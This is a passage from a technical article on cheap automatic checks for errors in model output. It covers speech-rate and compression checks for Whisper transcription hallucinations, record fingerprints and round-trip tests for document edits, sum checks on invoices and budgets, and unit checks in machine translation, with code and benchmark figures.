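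Short invented phrases pass the check either way. Whisper transcribed another clip as "Cinderella danced with the prince and... Thank you for watching!" If the speaker took three seconds to say the first six words, the full ten come to 3.3 words a second, or 200 a minute, which is fast but possible. A limit of L words a second allows up to L × v − s invented words, where s is the number of words spoken. Someone who speaks for 20 seconds at an ordinary pace says about 50 words, so with a limit of 5 words a second, the transcript could contain about 50 invented words without exceeding the limit.

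The check also has to run on short stretches of audio. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, so 60 invented words raise the average by only one word a minute. The safest method is to split the recording with the voice activity detector first and send each piece to the recogniser separately, because the engineer then knows the length of each piece from the audio itself.

### Where false alarms come from

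The alternative is to use the times that the recogniser reports for each word, but these are often wrong. nyrahealth, which makes a rival recogniser called CrisperWhisper, scored Whisper large-v3's word times between 0.48 and 0.66 out of 1 on three datasets, and its own model's between 0.69 and 0.80. If Whisper wrongly times a six-word sentence at 0.8 seconds, the speech rate comes out at 7.5 words a second even though the transcript is correct.

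Reported times do support one very simple check, because no word can end after the recording does. The compilers of *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (2024) reviewed more than 100 segments of Whisper transcripts by hand and found one invented passage. Its times ran past the end of the audio file. (A check should allow a small margin for rounding.)

Some people, such as auctioneers and US competitive debaters, speak faster than five words a second. Two people talking at once can also double the number of words per voiced second. The rate is unreliable for very short clips because a quick "thank you" can take 0.35 seconds, or 5.7 words a second. If the detector misses quiet speech, v is too small and the rate too high. Mistaking music for speech makes v too large, so invented words pass the check.

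Counting words doesn't work in every language. Zolkepli notes that Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao, Burmese and Khmer don't put spaces between words, so the code above would count a whole Thai sentence as one word and pass almost any transcript. Characters per second is the usual substitute, but each writing system needs its own limit because a Chinese character stands for about a syllable and a Latin letter for much less. Limits on word length vary even among European languages. *Fast Streaming Transducer ASR Prototyping via Knowledge Distillation with Whisper* (2024) discarded transcripts containing words longer than 16 characters in English, 20 in French and 30 in German.

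Numerals mostly make the check miss errors, because they lower the word count. "Twenty twenty-six" takes three words to say, but a recogniser may write it as 2026, which counts as one. If the engineer adds a lower limit on speech rate, numerals also cause false alarms, because a clip full of phone numbers seems to have too little text.

A lower limit is still useful for catching empty transcripts. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had trained to output nothing for noise. It produced words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it also returned nothing for 58% of the clips in which someone was actually repeating a word. The limit needs to allow for slow speakers. Speakers with aphasia average 83 words per voiced minute, well below the control group, so a limit based on typical speakers would raise false alarms mostly on people with speech impairments.

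### How well speech rate separates good transcripts from bad ones

Nobody seems to have published precision and recall for a speech-rate limit on its own. Wilmet and Du recommend using characters per second to detect invented text, but they give neither a threshold nor a measure of accuracy.

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It uses the human labels from HALAS for 3,611 transcripts by Whisper large-v3, 858 of which contained inventions. It reports the AUROC for each signal, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

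| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Characters per second | 0.68 |
| How unexpected the wording is to a small language model | 0.66 |
| How well a second speech model can match the text to the audio | 0.61 |
| Presence of a known invented phrase | 0.54 |
| Share of very common words such as "the" | 0.51 |
| Repeated five-word sequences | 0.50 |

Speech rate did best of the six, but its score of 0.68 is too low for a useful alarm on this kind of audio. It scored low mainly because most of the inventions were tiny. On average, ten phrases accounted for 55% of a recogniser's inventions, and the most common across all seven recognisers included "you", "thank you" and "okay". If someone says 12 words in five seconds and Whisper adds "you", the rate rises only from 2.4 to 2.6 words a second.

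The speech-rate check might also work better in live use than it did in the test, because the annotators removed clips with no speech, where it should do best. Jasiński and colleagues also seem to have calculated the rate over the whole clip instead of the voiced part. Using voiced time would probably help with clips that contain long pauses, but the check still wouldn't catch an extra "you".

Nvidia's practice is consistent with this. Its *Source code for sdp.processors.inference.asr.utils.whisper_hallucinations* (2025) defines a filter that removes suspicious Whisper transcripts from training data. The filter checks for repetition, overlong words and known phrases. It also has a setting called `char_rate_threshold`, with a default of 4, but a comment marks the setting as unused and kept only for compatibility. The code doesn't explain why. If the unit is characters per second, 4 could only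 have been a lower limit, because ordinary English runs at 12 or more.

### Repetition and compression

A decoder can get stuck and write the same phrase over and over. Whisper has a built-in check for this, which compresses the text in the way a zip file does and compares the sizes. Compression programs replace repeated strings with short references to the first copy, so repetitive text shrinks a lot:

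compression ratio = size of the text ÷ size of the compressed text

The Whisper paper, as quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Whisper hallucination*, sets the limit on the compression ratio at 2.4. Above that, Whisper transcribes the audio again with more randomness. Ordinary English in a 30-second window usually has a ratio below 2. "Thank you." repeated four times has a ratio of about 2.0 and passes, while five copies reach about 2.6 and fail. A single "Thank you for watching!" has a ratio of about 0.7, because compression adds a few bytes of overhead that make it longer than the original. The check can therefore detect loops but not single invented sentences.

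The GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR* quotes a statement from Whisper's makers calling repeat loops the most common failure. In HALAS, however, loops appeared in only 1.1% of outputs on average, compared with 30.9% for inventions in general. This may be partly because Whisper's own check had already removed many of them. Zolkepli ran a smaller version of Whisper without the retries on clips that contained a known number of repetitions. The worst 5% of outputs had at least 18 times as many repetitions as the audio.

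Other repetition checks count words directly. Nvidia's filter flags a transcript if no more than 40% of its words are distinct. This catches "yes yes yes yes", but the share of distinct words tends to fall as a transcript gets longer, because people reuse words like "the" and "and", so the filter may also flag a long, correct transcript. The filter divides by the number of words, so an empty transcript, which is the correct output for silence, would crash it unless an earlier step had removed it.

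The podcast researchers dropped an episode if any one sequence of four consecutive words made up more than 5% of all such sequences in its transcript. This removed about 11% of their episodes. They don't report how many of those transcripts were faulty, and a repeated jingle or chorus might also exceed the limit. The 5% threshold suits hour-long episodes but not short clips. A 20-word transcript contains only 17 such sequences, so each makes up at least 5.9% of the total and every transcript of that length would fail.

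### Text over silence and known phrases

If a clip contains no speech, any words in its transcript are wrong. This rule is as close to a hard constraint as speech recognition offers, but the reliability of the check depends almost entirely on the voice activity detector. Zolkepli collected 4,421 real recordings in which a detector found no speech, and three versions of Whisper produced words for every one. The rule would have flagged all of them, though the failure rate is not typical because the collection consisted of audio on which a model had already failed.

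Whisper also tends to invent the same phrases in different recordings, so several groups have compiled lists of them. Researchers at AGH University of Krakow ran Whisper on audio without speech and collected the phrases it produced most often to use as a filter after transcription. Zolkepli merged that list with three others into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On the recordings without speech, 53.6% of the outputs from Whisper large-v3 exactly matched a phrase on the merged list.

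But about 18% to 22% of the outputs on clips from the same source that contained speech also matched, and people really do say "thank you". Zolkepli concludes that a phrase list works only once the audio is known to be blank. By then any text is wrong, so the list adds nothing to the silence check. The results from Jasiński and colleagues show the same weakness. Looking for known phrases gave an AUROC of 0.54, which rose to 0.78 when the researchers also used a correct transcript to check whether the speaker had said the phrase.

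Nvidia's filter flags a transcript only if the whole text matches a listed phrase. It therefore doesn't flag the transcript of a talk that ends with the speaker thanking the audience, but it also misses the line about Cinderella.

### Signals from inside the model

Whisper has two more built-in limits, which use the model's own probabilities instead of the finished text. One is on the average log-probability of the words, a measure of the model's confidence, and defaults to −1. The other is on the estimated probability that the audio contains no speech, and defaults to 0.6. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that with both limits at their defaults, 63% to 95% of clips without speech still got through, depending on the dataset. Jasiński and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these two signals and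 the compression ratio, but its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was only 23.6%.

More elaborate methods do better. Jasiński and colleagues trained a small neural network on the decoder's internal activity and reached 58% precision and 67% recall. *Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts* (Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf, 2026) looks for sudden drops in confidence between neighbouring pieces of text. Waldendorf and colleagues use attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. The attention of some components moves steadily through the audio during a correct transcription, but often concentrates on the first moments of the recording when the model invents text.

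These detectors need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and they may not transfer to new audio. One of the attention-based detectors for Qwen-2-Audio had a precision of 54% and a recall of 58% on parliamentary speeches similar to its training data. On phone calls it flagged two thirds of all clips, and precision fell to 29%.

According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, offers none of the settings for Whisper's built-in limits on compression, log-probability and silence. The compression and silence checks are easy to rebuild outside the model because they need only the text and the audio.

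### Simple rules compared with a judge model

The most quoted evidence against simple rules comes from Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*. They had people label 500 transcripts that differed greatly from the correct text, then compared those labels with the labels given by a language model, GPT-4o mini, and by a rule from earlier research. The agreement score was 0.71 between two people, 0.60 between GPT-4o mini and people, and 0.00 between the rule and people.

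The rule they tested flags a transcript that is fluent but has many wrong words and a different meaning from the correct one. It is not a runtime check, because it needs the correct transcript, and it is not a speech-rate check, because it ignores the length of the audio. The score of exactly zero is also strange, because agreement should include cases where neither flags a problem, and the researchers' examples include one. The other examples do show the rule missing obvious inventions, such as "Thank you." in place of "ripped ocean jumper".

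Jasiński and colleagues got a different result by training a classifier to combine many text measurements instead of fixing the thresholds by hand. With the correct transcript available, the classifier had an F1 score of 62.8%, compared with 58.7% for the best language model they tried. Without the correct transcript, as at runtime, the classifier's score fell to 37.7% and the language model's to 32.8%. A judge model that reads only the text is therefore no better at this task than measurements that take little compute. All the approaches they compared missed 12% of the inventions. Nearly all of these were single words such as "was", which nobody could identify without listening to the clip.

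### Synthetic speech that does not fit its text

The same arithmetic can check text-to-speech systems. They can repeat words, skip them or keep talking after the text has ended, and these errors often make the audio too long or too short for the text. Zolkepli tested one system that copies a voice from a short sample, and half of its clips were more than 3.27 times as long as the recordings they were meant to match.

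In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) used clip length to compare five voice-cloning set-ups. They flagged any clip that lasted more than one second per word, or more than 1.5 times as long as a real person's recording of the same text. Two of the researchers listened to 100 flagged and 100 unflagged clips, and found repeated, skipped or invented words in 54 of the flagged clips and 3 of the unflagged ones.

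Precision was therefore 54%. The reported recall of 94.7% (54 of 57 errors) applies only to a sample in which half of the clips had been flagged. In normal use the rule flags far fewer, such as 4.1% of the clips from Qwen3-TTS in its default mode. If the same error rates held there, recall would be only about 43%, because most of the errors would be among the much larger number of unflagged clips.

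At runtime there is normally no real recording to compare with, so only the maximum of one second per word can be checked. This rule needs the same care with numerals as the check on transcripts. "Call 020 7946 0958" counts as four words but takes about five seconds to read aloud, so the rule would flag a correct clip. The rule also has no minimum, so it can't detect a clip in which the system skipped half the sentence. A minimum of 0.2 seconds per word, equivalent to the earlier limit of five words a second, would catch the worst of these.

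## Checking that counts and records survive a transformation

When a model sorts a table or splits a file, a program can read the original and compare the output with it exactly. Many of the constraints are therefore hard, unlike a limit on speech rate, which has to be loose because nobody knows exactly how many words a recording contains.

If a task only involves sorting, an ordinary program should do it. People use models when part of the work needs judgement, such as deciding whether "pizza for volunteers" counts as catering or as an event cost. A short program can't check that decision, but it can check that the entry is still in the accounts afterwards, with the same amount.

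### What each operation preserves

| Operation | What survives | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Every record | The output has the same records as the input |
| Splitting into several files | Every record, once | The files together have the same records, and their totals add up to the original total |
| Merging files | Every record | The same check in reverse |
| Reformatting, such as a spreadsheet to JSON | Every value | Parse both versions and compare the values |
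| Filtering | The records that are kept | Every output record also appears in the input |
| Adding a column | All the old columns | Ignore the new column and compare the rest |
| Converting a currency | Every record except its amount | Each new amount divided by the old one gives the same rate, apart from rounding |
| Editing one passage | Everything outside the passage | Compare the rest line by line |

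For an input x and output y, let R(x) and R(y) be the collections of records in each, counting repeats. Sorting requires R(y) = R(x), and filtering requires R(y) ⊆ R(x). The filtering condition is much weaker, since an empty table satisfies it. When a model splits records into files, checking records and totals doesn't catch a record put in the wrong file. If the model puts a pizza purchase in the file for office rent, every record is still present and the totals still add up.

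Many instructions combine several operations, and the output is only sure to preserve the properties that every operation preserves. A model that sorts a ledger and converts it to euros should return every transaction, but the column total will no longer match the original. If the model sorts and converts in separate calls, the engineer can check both the transactions and the total after the sort, and only the transactions after the conversion.

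### Four checks on one ledger

Suppose a model has to sort these four payments alphabetically by description. The last column shows the amounts in its output.

| ID | Date | Description | Original amount | Amount in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 3 March | Office rent | 1,200.00 | 1,200.00 |
| 104 | 12 March | Pizza | 64.50 | 312.00 |
| 102 | 5 March | Printer ink | 85.40 | 85.40 |
| 103 | 9 March | Train tickets | 312.00 | 64.50 |

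The model has sorted the rows correctly but swapped the amounts for the pizza and the train tickets. An engineer could run four checks on the result, roughly in order of strength:

| Check | Original | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | 4 | 4 | Pass |
| Set of identifiers | 101, 102, 103, 104 | 101, 102, 103, 104 | Pass |
| Total of the amounts | 1,661.90 | 1,661.90 | Pass |
| Fingerprint of each record | Four fingerprints | Two of the four differ | Alarm |

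A fingerprint is a short code computed from all the fields of a record, usually with a hash function. A hash function turns text of any length into a code of fixed length and practically never gives two different texts the same code. Changing any field changes the fingerprint, so an amount can't move to another row unnoticed.

```python
import hashlib
from collections import Counter
from decimal import Decimal

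def fingerprint(row):
    amount = f'{Decimal(row["amount"].replace(",", "")):.2f}'
    fields = [row["id"].strip(), row["date"].strip(),
              row["description"].strip().lower(), amount]
    return hashlib.sha256("|".join(fields).encode()).hexdigest()

def check_records(before, after):
    if not before and not after:
        return "not applicable"
    same = Counter(map(fingerprint, before)) == Counter(map(fingerprint, after))
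    return "pass" if same else "alarm"
```

`Counter` records how often each fingerprint occurs, so the check also detects when a model drops one of two identical rows. Comparing the rows directly works just as well for a small table. Hashes are useful when the table is very large or when the monitor shouldn't keep a copy of confidential data.

Any output that passes the fingerprint check also passes the other three, at least for the fields in the fingerprint. Among the weaker checks, the column total and identifier checks each catch errors the other misses. The total catches a mistyped amount, and the identifiers catch a payment replaced by an invented one for the same sum. None of the four checks tests row order.

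The strongest check is also the easiest to trigger by accident. If the model writes "2026-03-03" for "3 March", every fingerprint changes even though no information is lost. The code above ignores capital letters, stray spaces and the comma in 1,200.00, and a real version would also convert dates to one format. If the task changes a field on purpose, the engineer leaves that field out of the fingerprint.

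### How much models lose when they edit

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how well documents survive repeated editing. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments built around real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Testing edits normally requires someone to write out the correct result of each one, but the researchers avoided this by pairing every instruction with its reverse.

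In one pair of edits, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. The merge runs in a new session, with no memory of the split. If the model makes no mistakes, the merged ledger matches the original, so the result can be checked against it. Each test runs ten such round trips (20 edits) in sequence, each starting from the previous one's output.

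The scores below are averages across the fields, and 100 means that the document came back intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The 19 models lost or damaged about 50% of the content on average, and the top three about 25%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models handled almost without loss. Splitting, merging and classifying were among the hardest operations for GPT-5.2, the only model for which the researchers compared operations, although the differences were small. A program can easily check that every record is still there after these operations.

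Scores were much lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. All four models tested scored lower when given tools to read and write files and run code, by about six points on average. The tool set-up was basic, though, and the tasks were chosen so that a short program could not do them alone.

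Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. A record check after every edit is one such loop, and it needs less compute than most. It also suits the way most of the damage occurred. The models often returned a document almost intact for several rounds and then lost ten points or more in a single round trip, and such drops accounted for at least 80% of the total loss in every model. If a check catches the bad edit at once, the system can restore the previous version before later edits build on the error.

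Losses depend on the task as well as the number of steps. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), models passed a message along a chain, rewriting it faithfully at each step. After six steps, strong models still preserved at least 97.3% of the facts the researchers asked about. Heavy losses seem to need either a weak model or a task that transforms the content, such as splitting a ledger.

Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released after March 2026, and the 25% figure is probably out of date. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. *DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark that also tests whether edits preserve the rest of a document, still found that performance fell substantially on longer tasks.

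### Scoring by parser, and what a round trip can't show

To compare the returned document with the original, Laban and colleagues wrote a parser for each field, which turns a document into structured data. A recipe becomes a list of ingredients with quantities and units, a list of steps and a list of tips. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but writing 800 g lowers it a lot. They tested each parser by deleting K of a document's N blocks and requiring a score no higher than 1 − K/N.

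They also found and fixed false alarms. When a round trip scored very low, they checked whether the model had failed or the parser had rejected a correct document over a detail such as its quotation marks.

Round-trip checks have several limitations. A model that returns the document unchanged both times gets a perfect score. GPT-5.4 judged that models had attempted at least part of the instruction in about 94% of the steps it reviewed, but had done only part of it in about 17%, and a half-finished edit is probably easier to reverse. The score also can't show which of the two steps caused an error. The method excludes edits without a unique reverse, such as making a text more persuasive. Any content that the parser ignores can change without affecting the score.

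An engineer could use a round trip at runtime too, by asking the model to undo its edit and comparing the result with the original. This requires a second model call, so it is a metamorphic relation rather than an invariant check.

General-purpose similarity measures were poor substitutes for the parsers. Laban and colleagues checked how well several of them agreed with the parsers' scores using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two scores rank documents in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. GPT-5.4 as a judge did best, with a ρ of 0.63, but this fell to 0.47 on the harder cases, where the returned document was within 20% of the original's length. Measures that compare only characters or word sequences got about 0.4 on those cases. They tended to lower the score for harmless changes of wording or layout, while the judges tended to miss small changes with large consequences.

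The comparison may overstate the gap because it treats the parser scores as the truth. Giving tips 20% of a recipe's score is a judgment call, and a judge with different priorities would rank some documents differently without being wrong. Still, a similarity score for a whole ledger is poorly suited to finding a wrong amount, because changing two digits in a file of 10,000 characters leaves the text 99.98% the same.

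### Missing rows and altered rows

How useful a row count is depends on whether models drop content or change it. Laban and colleagues estimated both for the 38 fields in which the number of elements, such as ledger entries, is meaningful. If the original has n elements, the returned document has m, and the score is s (from 0 to 1), then:

coverage = m/n, or 1 if m is larger than n

share lost to deletion = 1 − coverage

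share lost to alteration = coverage − s

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 0.80, deletion accounts for 5 percentage points of the loss and alteration for the other 15.

Deletion made up 70–73% of the loss in the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. A separate analysis that sorted individual failures by type found a smaller difference between models, with deletion accounting for 28–43% of failures. In both analyses, the stronger models' errors mostly altered content instead of deleting it.

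A count is therefore a good check on a weak model but much less useful on a strong one. The formula slightly overstates how well the count works. If a model drops one entry and invents another, n and m are equal, so the formula treats the whole loss as alteration and a row count misses the error. Comparing identifiers would catch the error if the invented entry had a new identifier. The engineer needs totals or fingerprints to catch an amount that changed inside an existing row.

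These figures are shares of the damage, not of the documents. One missing row is enough for a count to flag a ledger that also contains a dozen altered amounts, so a count may flag more than 22–27% of the faulty documents.

### Edits that should leave the rest alone

Reports and contracts have no rows to fingerprint, but an instruction to change one passage implies that the others stay the same. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) enforces this with an "edit contract". If the instruction is to change a scientific paper's title, for example, the contract allows at most two changed lines in one named file and lists three fragments that must survive exactly, including the author's name. Ordinary code checks the proposed edit against the contract and saves it only if it complies. The contract also names the version of the document that the model read, so the model can't overwrite changes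 a colleague has made since.

In one test, the researchers planted faults in edits to document projects and ran each method 180 times. With contracts, no planted faults reached the saved document. Two methods that applied the model's changes without a contract let through 132 and 120. Git, the standard program for combining changes to files, merged 176 of the 180 edits without reporting a conflict, but let through 123 faults. Git checks only whether two people's changes conflict, so it can't detect that an edit deleted a citation when the instruction was to change the title.

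The score of zero applies only to the kinds of fault that the contracts were designed to stop. A misspelled new title would still pass, because it would fit within two changed lines and preserve all three fragments. A contract can also be too tight and block good edits. A language model drafted the contracts from the instructions, and in a separate test only 24 of 48 drafts allowed the intended edit without unnecessary restrictions. After a second model reviewed them, 31 did.

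### Parts that must add up to a stated total

When a model reads figures from a scanned invoice, the program can't compare records because the original is only an image. But it can check the figures in invoices and accounts against each other. On an invoice, line items add up to a subtotal, and the subtotal plus tax gives the total. On a balance sheet, assets equal liabilities plus equity. The same figure also often appears in two places. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial statements with planted errors, uses the rules that net income must match between the income statement and the cash flow statement, and closing cash between the cash flow statement and the balance sheet.

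Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, tested such rules on receipts. They report how many extractions passed and how many were entirely correct before and after the failures were removed. For a small model trained on CORD, one of their two sets of receipts, these figures give the following counts per 100 documents:

| | Extraction has an error | Extraction is correct | Total |
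|---|---|---|---|
| Sums don't agree | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Sums agree | 14 | 71 | 85 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Precision is therefore 80%, recall 46% and the false alarm rate about 4%. These are good results for a few additions and comparisons, though the precision is a rough estimate because there were only 15 alarms. Many of the 14 missed errors could be in fields that aren't part of any sum, such as the name of an item.

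The false alarm rate is close to the rate in the researchers' own corrected labels, where 3.5% of the documents in CORD and 4.5% in the other set, SROIE, broke at least one rule. The most common cause was confusion between commas and full stops, since 1.200 can mean one thousand two hundred or one and a fifth. The second most common was receipts that didn't fit the assumed structure, such as those that gave a discount only as a percentage. Some images were cut off or unreadable, and a few receipts had wrong sums on them.

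An alarm is false if the model faithfully copied a total that was already wrong in the source, as with the wrong weekday on the action items. Professionally prepared accounts contain such errors too. *FinAuditing* (2025) draws on company filings that failed an automatic rule comparing a reported figure with the sum of its components. If the alarm shows both the stated total and the calculated one, a reader can check the original to see whether the error came from the source or the model.

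Checks on sums need a tolerance for rounding. Hemmer and colleagues allow a difference of 0.5%, which is reasonable for small bills but would let through an error of 50 euros on an invoice for 10,000. An engineer can calculate a tighter limit from the number of rounded values. If 20 lines and their total are each rounded to the nearest cent, each can be off by at most half a cent, so the difference can't exceed 21 × 0.5, or 10.5 cents. Some invoices state the rounding, and *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) includes it in the rule that net amount plus tax plus round-off equals gross amount. In accounts rounded to the nearest million, the same calculation gives a tolerance of several million, so the check misses errors smaller than that.

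A sum check can't detect an error in a figure the model didn't extract. Hemmer and colleagues skip any rule with a missing value, and their program calculates some missing values from others. If a model extracts only the line items, the program computes the total from them, so the two agree. This probably explains much of the result for Pixtral-12B, which they used without extra training. Of 100 CORD receipts, 44 passed every check, but only two of those were entirely correct. When they sampled 16 answers for each receipt and kept one that passed, 83 receipts passed and only three were correct. A better rule is to require the model to copy the printed total, and to have the check return "not applicable" when it doesn't.

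### Looking for each value in the source

Hemmer and colleagues also checked that every extracted value appears word for word in the text that a character-recognition program had read from the image. The same rule was a hard constraint for quotes in the action items because the transcript itself was the input. The recognised text, however, is an imperfect copy of the image, so the check rejects a correct value if the program has misread one of its digits. It also rejects a correct address if the program has read the lines in the wrong order.

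The results for SROIE suggest that this did cause problems, although the researchers say it caused none in their experiments. The trained model got only 17% of those receipts entirely right. The word-for-word check flagged about 41% of the wrong extractions and 29% of the correct ones, which is not much better than flagging receipts at random. Its precision was still about 87%, but only because 83% of the extractions were wrong. Among the receipts that passed this check, the arithmetic rules flagged about 29% of the wrong extractions and only about 3% of the correct ones.

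A looser search helps with such cases. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system that accepts near matches at a lower score and looks for the value beside a label such as "Total:". The label matters because a plain search for a total of 12.00 would also accept 12.00 listed as the price of a sandwich.

### Finding the faulty row in a long document

Large public accounts have totals at many levels, which makes it possible to locate errors as well as detect them. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to read seven volumes of budget documents from the Indian state of Karnataka, more than 1,000 pages in total. Their program compared items with the totals above them, and totals that appeared in two different tables with each other. Of 2,311 checks, 1,952 (84%) passed.

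When a check failed, the program reported the page, the row and the column. In one row on page 3, the figures for two of the four budget columns did not add up, so a person needed to reread only those two columns.

Comparisons between two copies of a total passed 96% of the time, while checks that items added up to their total passed only 80%. A gap like this can appear even if the model reads items and totals equally accurately, because a sum involves more numbers. If the model misreads 1% of all numbers at random, a check of 20 items against their total will fail about 19% of the time, and a comparison of two numbers about 2%. The pass rate therefore can't be used as an accuracy rate. Aggarwal and colleagues had no correct version of the data, so nobody can calculate the precision or recall of their checks.

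### Tasks that conserve less

A summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, so we shouldn't expect it to preserve the number of sentences or any total. Some facts should survive, as should the figures in a translation, but finding them in running text is harder than comparing columns.

Removing duplicates is more awkward because it looks like it keeps everything, yet it lowers the row count and any total that counted a payment twice. If the duplicates are exact copies, every distinct fingerprint should still appear once, which is a strong check. But people usually give the job to a model because the duplicates aren't exact. When the model merges "Acme Ltd, 12 High St" with "Acme Limited, 12 High Street", one identifier disappears, and the merged record may match neither original. The only check left is a weak one, that the output has no more rows than the input.

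If a model groups 400 payments into monthly totals, the individual records disappear, but the totals should add up to the same amount as the original payments. Joining two tables can change the sum too, because a customer with two addresses may appear twice in the result, with the same purchase counted each time.

As with the column of quotes on the action items, the engineer can often get a stronger check by asking the model for extra output. Laban and colleagues did this to make some edits reversible, for example by having the model save the original order of a document's sections in a separate file before rearranging them. When the task is to remove duplicates or filter rows, the model can return a second table of the rows it removed. If the model leaves the kept rows unedited, the fingerprints of the kept and removed rows together must exactly match those of the original rows. A person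 can then read the much shorter table of removed rows to see whether any should have stayed.

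## Checking numbers, units and dimensions

A translated news article should keep the figures of the original, but they are scattered through the text and may change form. In German, "2:30 p.m." becomes "14:30", "10,000" becomes "10.000", and "12" may become "zwölf". A check has to accept all of these changes and still flag six feet translated as six metres.

### Units in translated text

*SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) introduces seven checks for machine translation, mostly from English into German. They cover physical units, currencies, words such as "million", web addresses, numerical values, missing content and invented content.

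The unit check uses a table of allowed translations. These are some of its entries:

| English | Accepted in German |
|---|---|
| meter | meter, m |
| mm | Millimeter, Millimetern, mm |
| feet | Fuß, Füße, Fußende |
| mile | meile, meilen |
| sq.ft. | sq.ft., Quadratfuß, Quadratfuße |

If the English sentence contains a unit from the table, the German sentence must contain one of that unit's accepted translations. For example, Google's system translated "6 feet" as "6 Meter" in a reminder that students should stay 6 feet apart. The check raised an alarm because the German had no form of "Fuß".

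Under this rule, translating "10 miles" as "16 km" is also an error, although the conversion is right. Raunak and colleagues chose the strict rule because they didn't trust translation models to do arithmetic reliably.

Only 72% of the alarms from the first version of the check were correct, and it took two revisions to remove the false ones. For each version, people judged a random sample of 100 alarms from the translations of a million sentences.

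| Version | What changed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | 72% |
| 2 | Only units that follow a number count | 94% |
| 3 | Missing translations added to the table | 100% |

Many of the early false alarms came from idioms and vague distances. A good German translation of "missed by a mile" doesn't mention a mile, and "every inch of the main street" becomes every centimetre. "Several yards away" can become several metres without misleading anyone. Requiring a number before the unit removed these false alarms.

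Other false alarms came from gaps in the table. Two wildfire reports gave the burnt area in acres, which the system translated as "Morgen", a word the table didn't list. Dictionaries give "Morgen" for "acre", but the old Prussian Morgen was about 0.25 hectares, and an acre is about 0.4. The researchers removed a false alarm by adding the word, but they also accepted a translation that could mislead a careful reader.

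Raunak and colleagues accepted lower recall in exchange for precision, but didn't measure how much recall they lost. The final version of their check ignores "several feet" translated as "several miles", because there is no number. If a sentence mentions feet twice and the translation gets one of them right, the translation passes. Short entries can also match by accident, as when the code simply searches the German text for "m" and finds it in "vom". Because the check starts from the units in the English sentence, it can't detect a unit that appears only in the translation.

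### How the seven checks performed

For the final test, the researchers used 250,000 new sentences and a different translation system, the winner of the news task at the 2021 translation competition WMT21. Six of the seven checks had a precision of 100%, but some raised very few alarms. The last column below gives the lowest true precision consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

| Check | Alarms | Precision | Could be as low as |
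|---|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 70 | 100% | 96% |
| Numerical values | 67 | 92.5% | 85% |
| Physical units | 33 | 100% | 91% |
| Words such as "million" | 9 | 100% | 72% |
| Web addresses | 7 | 100% | 65% |
| Currencies | 4 | 100% | 47% |
| Invented content | 1 | 100% | 5% |

The five false alarms about numerical values involved fractions in unusual forms. In one, the source had "1.1/2 hours" and the translation had the correct value, one and a half hours, written in words.

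The check for missing content calls a second model, so it isn't an invariant check. That model is multilingual BERT, a neural network trained on many languages, which is used to match each English word with a German one. The check raises an alarm if too many content words have no match (more than ten in a sentence of under 50 tokens).

The check for invented content uses only counting, but part of it needs a large batch of translations. It looks for word pairs that repeat many times and any translation shared by five or more different sentences. It found that Microsoft's system had translated five unrelated fragments, including "Downtown L. A.", as the same two German section headings from Wikipedia.

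The seven checks together flagged about 0.3% of sentences translated by Google's system in January 2021, 0.05% of Amazon's and 0.03% of Microsoft's. They flagged 0.12% of the WMT21 winner's sentences. The true error rates must have been higher, since the checks miss some errors.

The researchers put precision first because these errors are so rare. The unit check flagged 133 of a million sentences from the WMT21 winner. A false alarm rate of one per thousand correct sentences would have produced about 1,000 flags, more than seven times as many.

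Unit errors may be more common in specialist documents than in news. Raunak and colleagues replaced the units in sentences with others of the same type, for example changing the length of a fossil tooth from 43 mm to 43 feet. Their own translation model then made new errors in 4,503 of about 204,000 sentences, or 2.2%. On ordinary news, their models made at most 151 such errors per million sentences, or about 0.015%.

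They also used the table to generate correct training examples. After training on 20,000 of these, the model made 2 flagged unit errors in 100,000 sentences, down from 19. In both remaining cases, the model had dropped the whole clause containing the unit.

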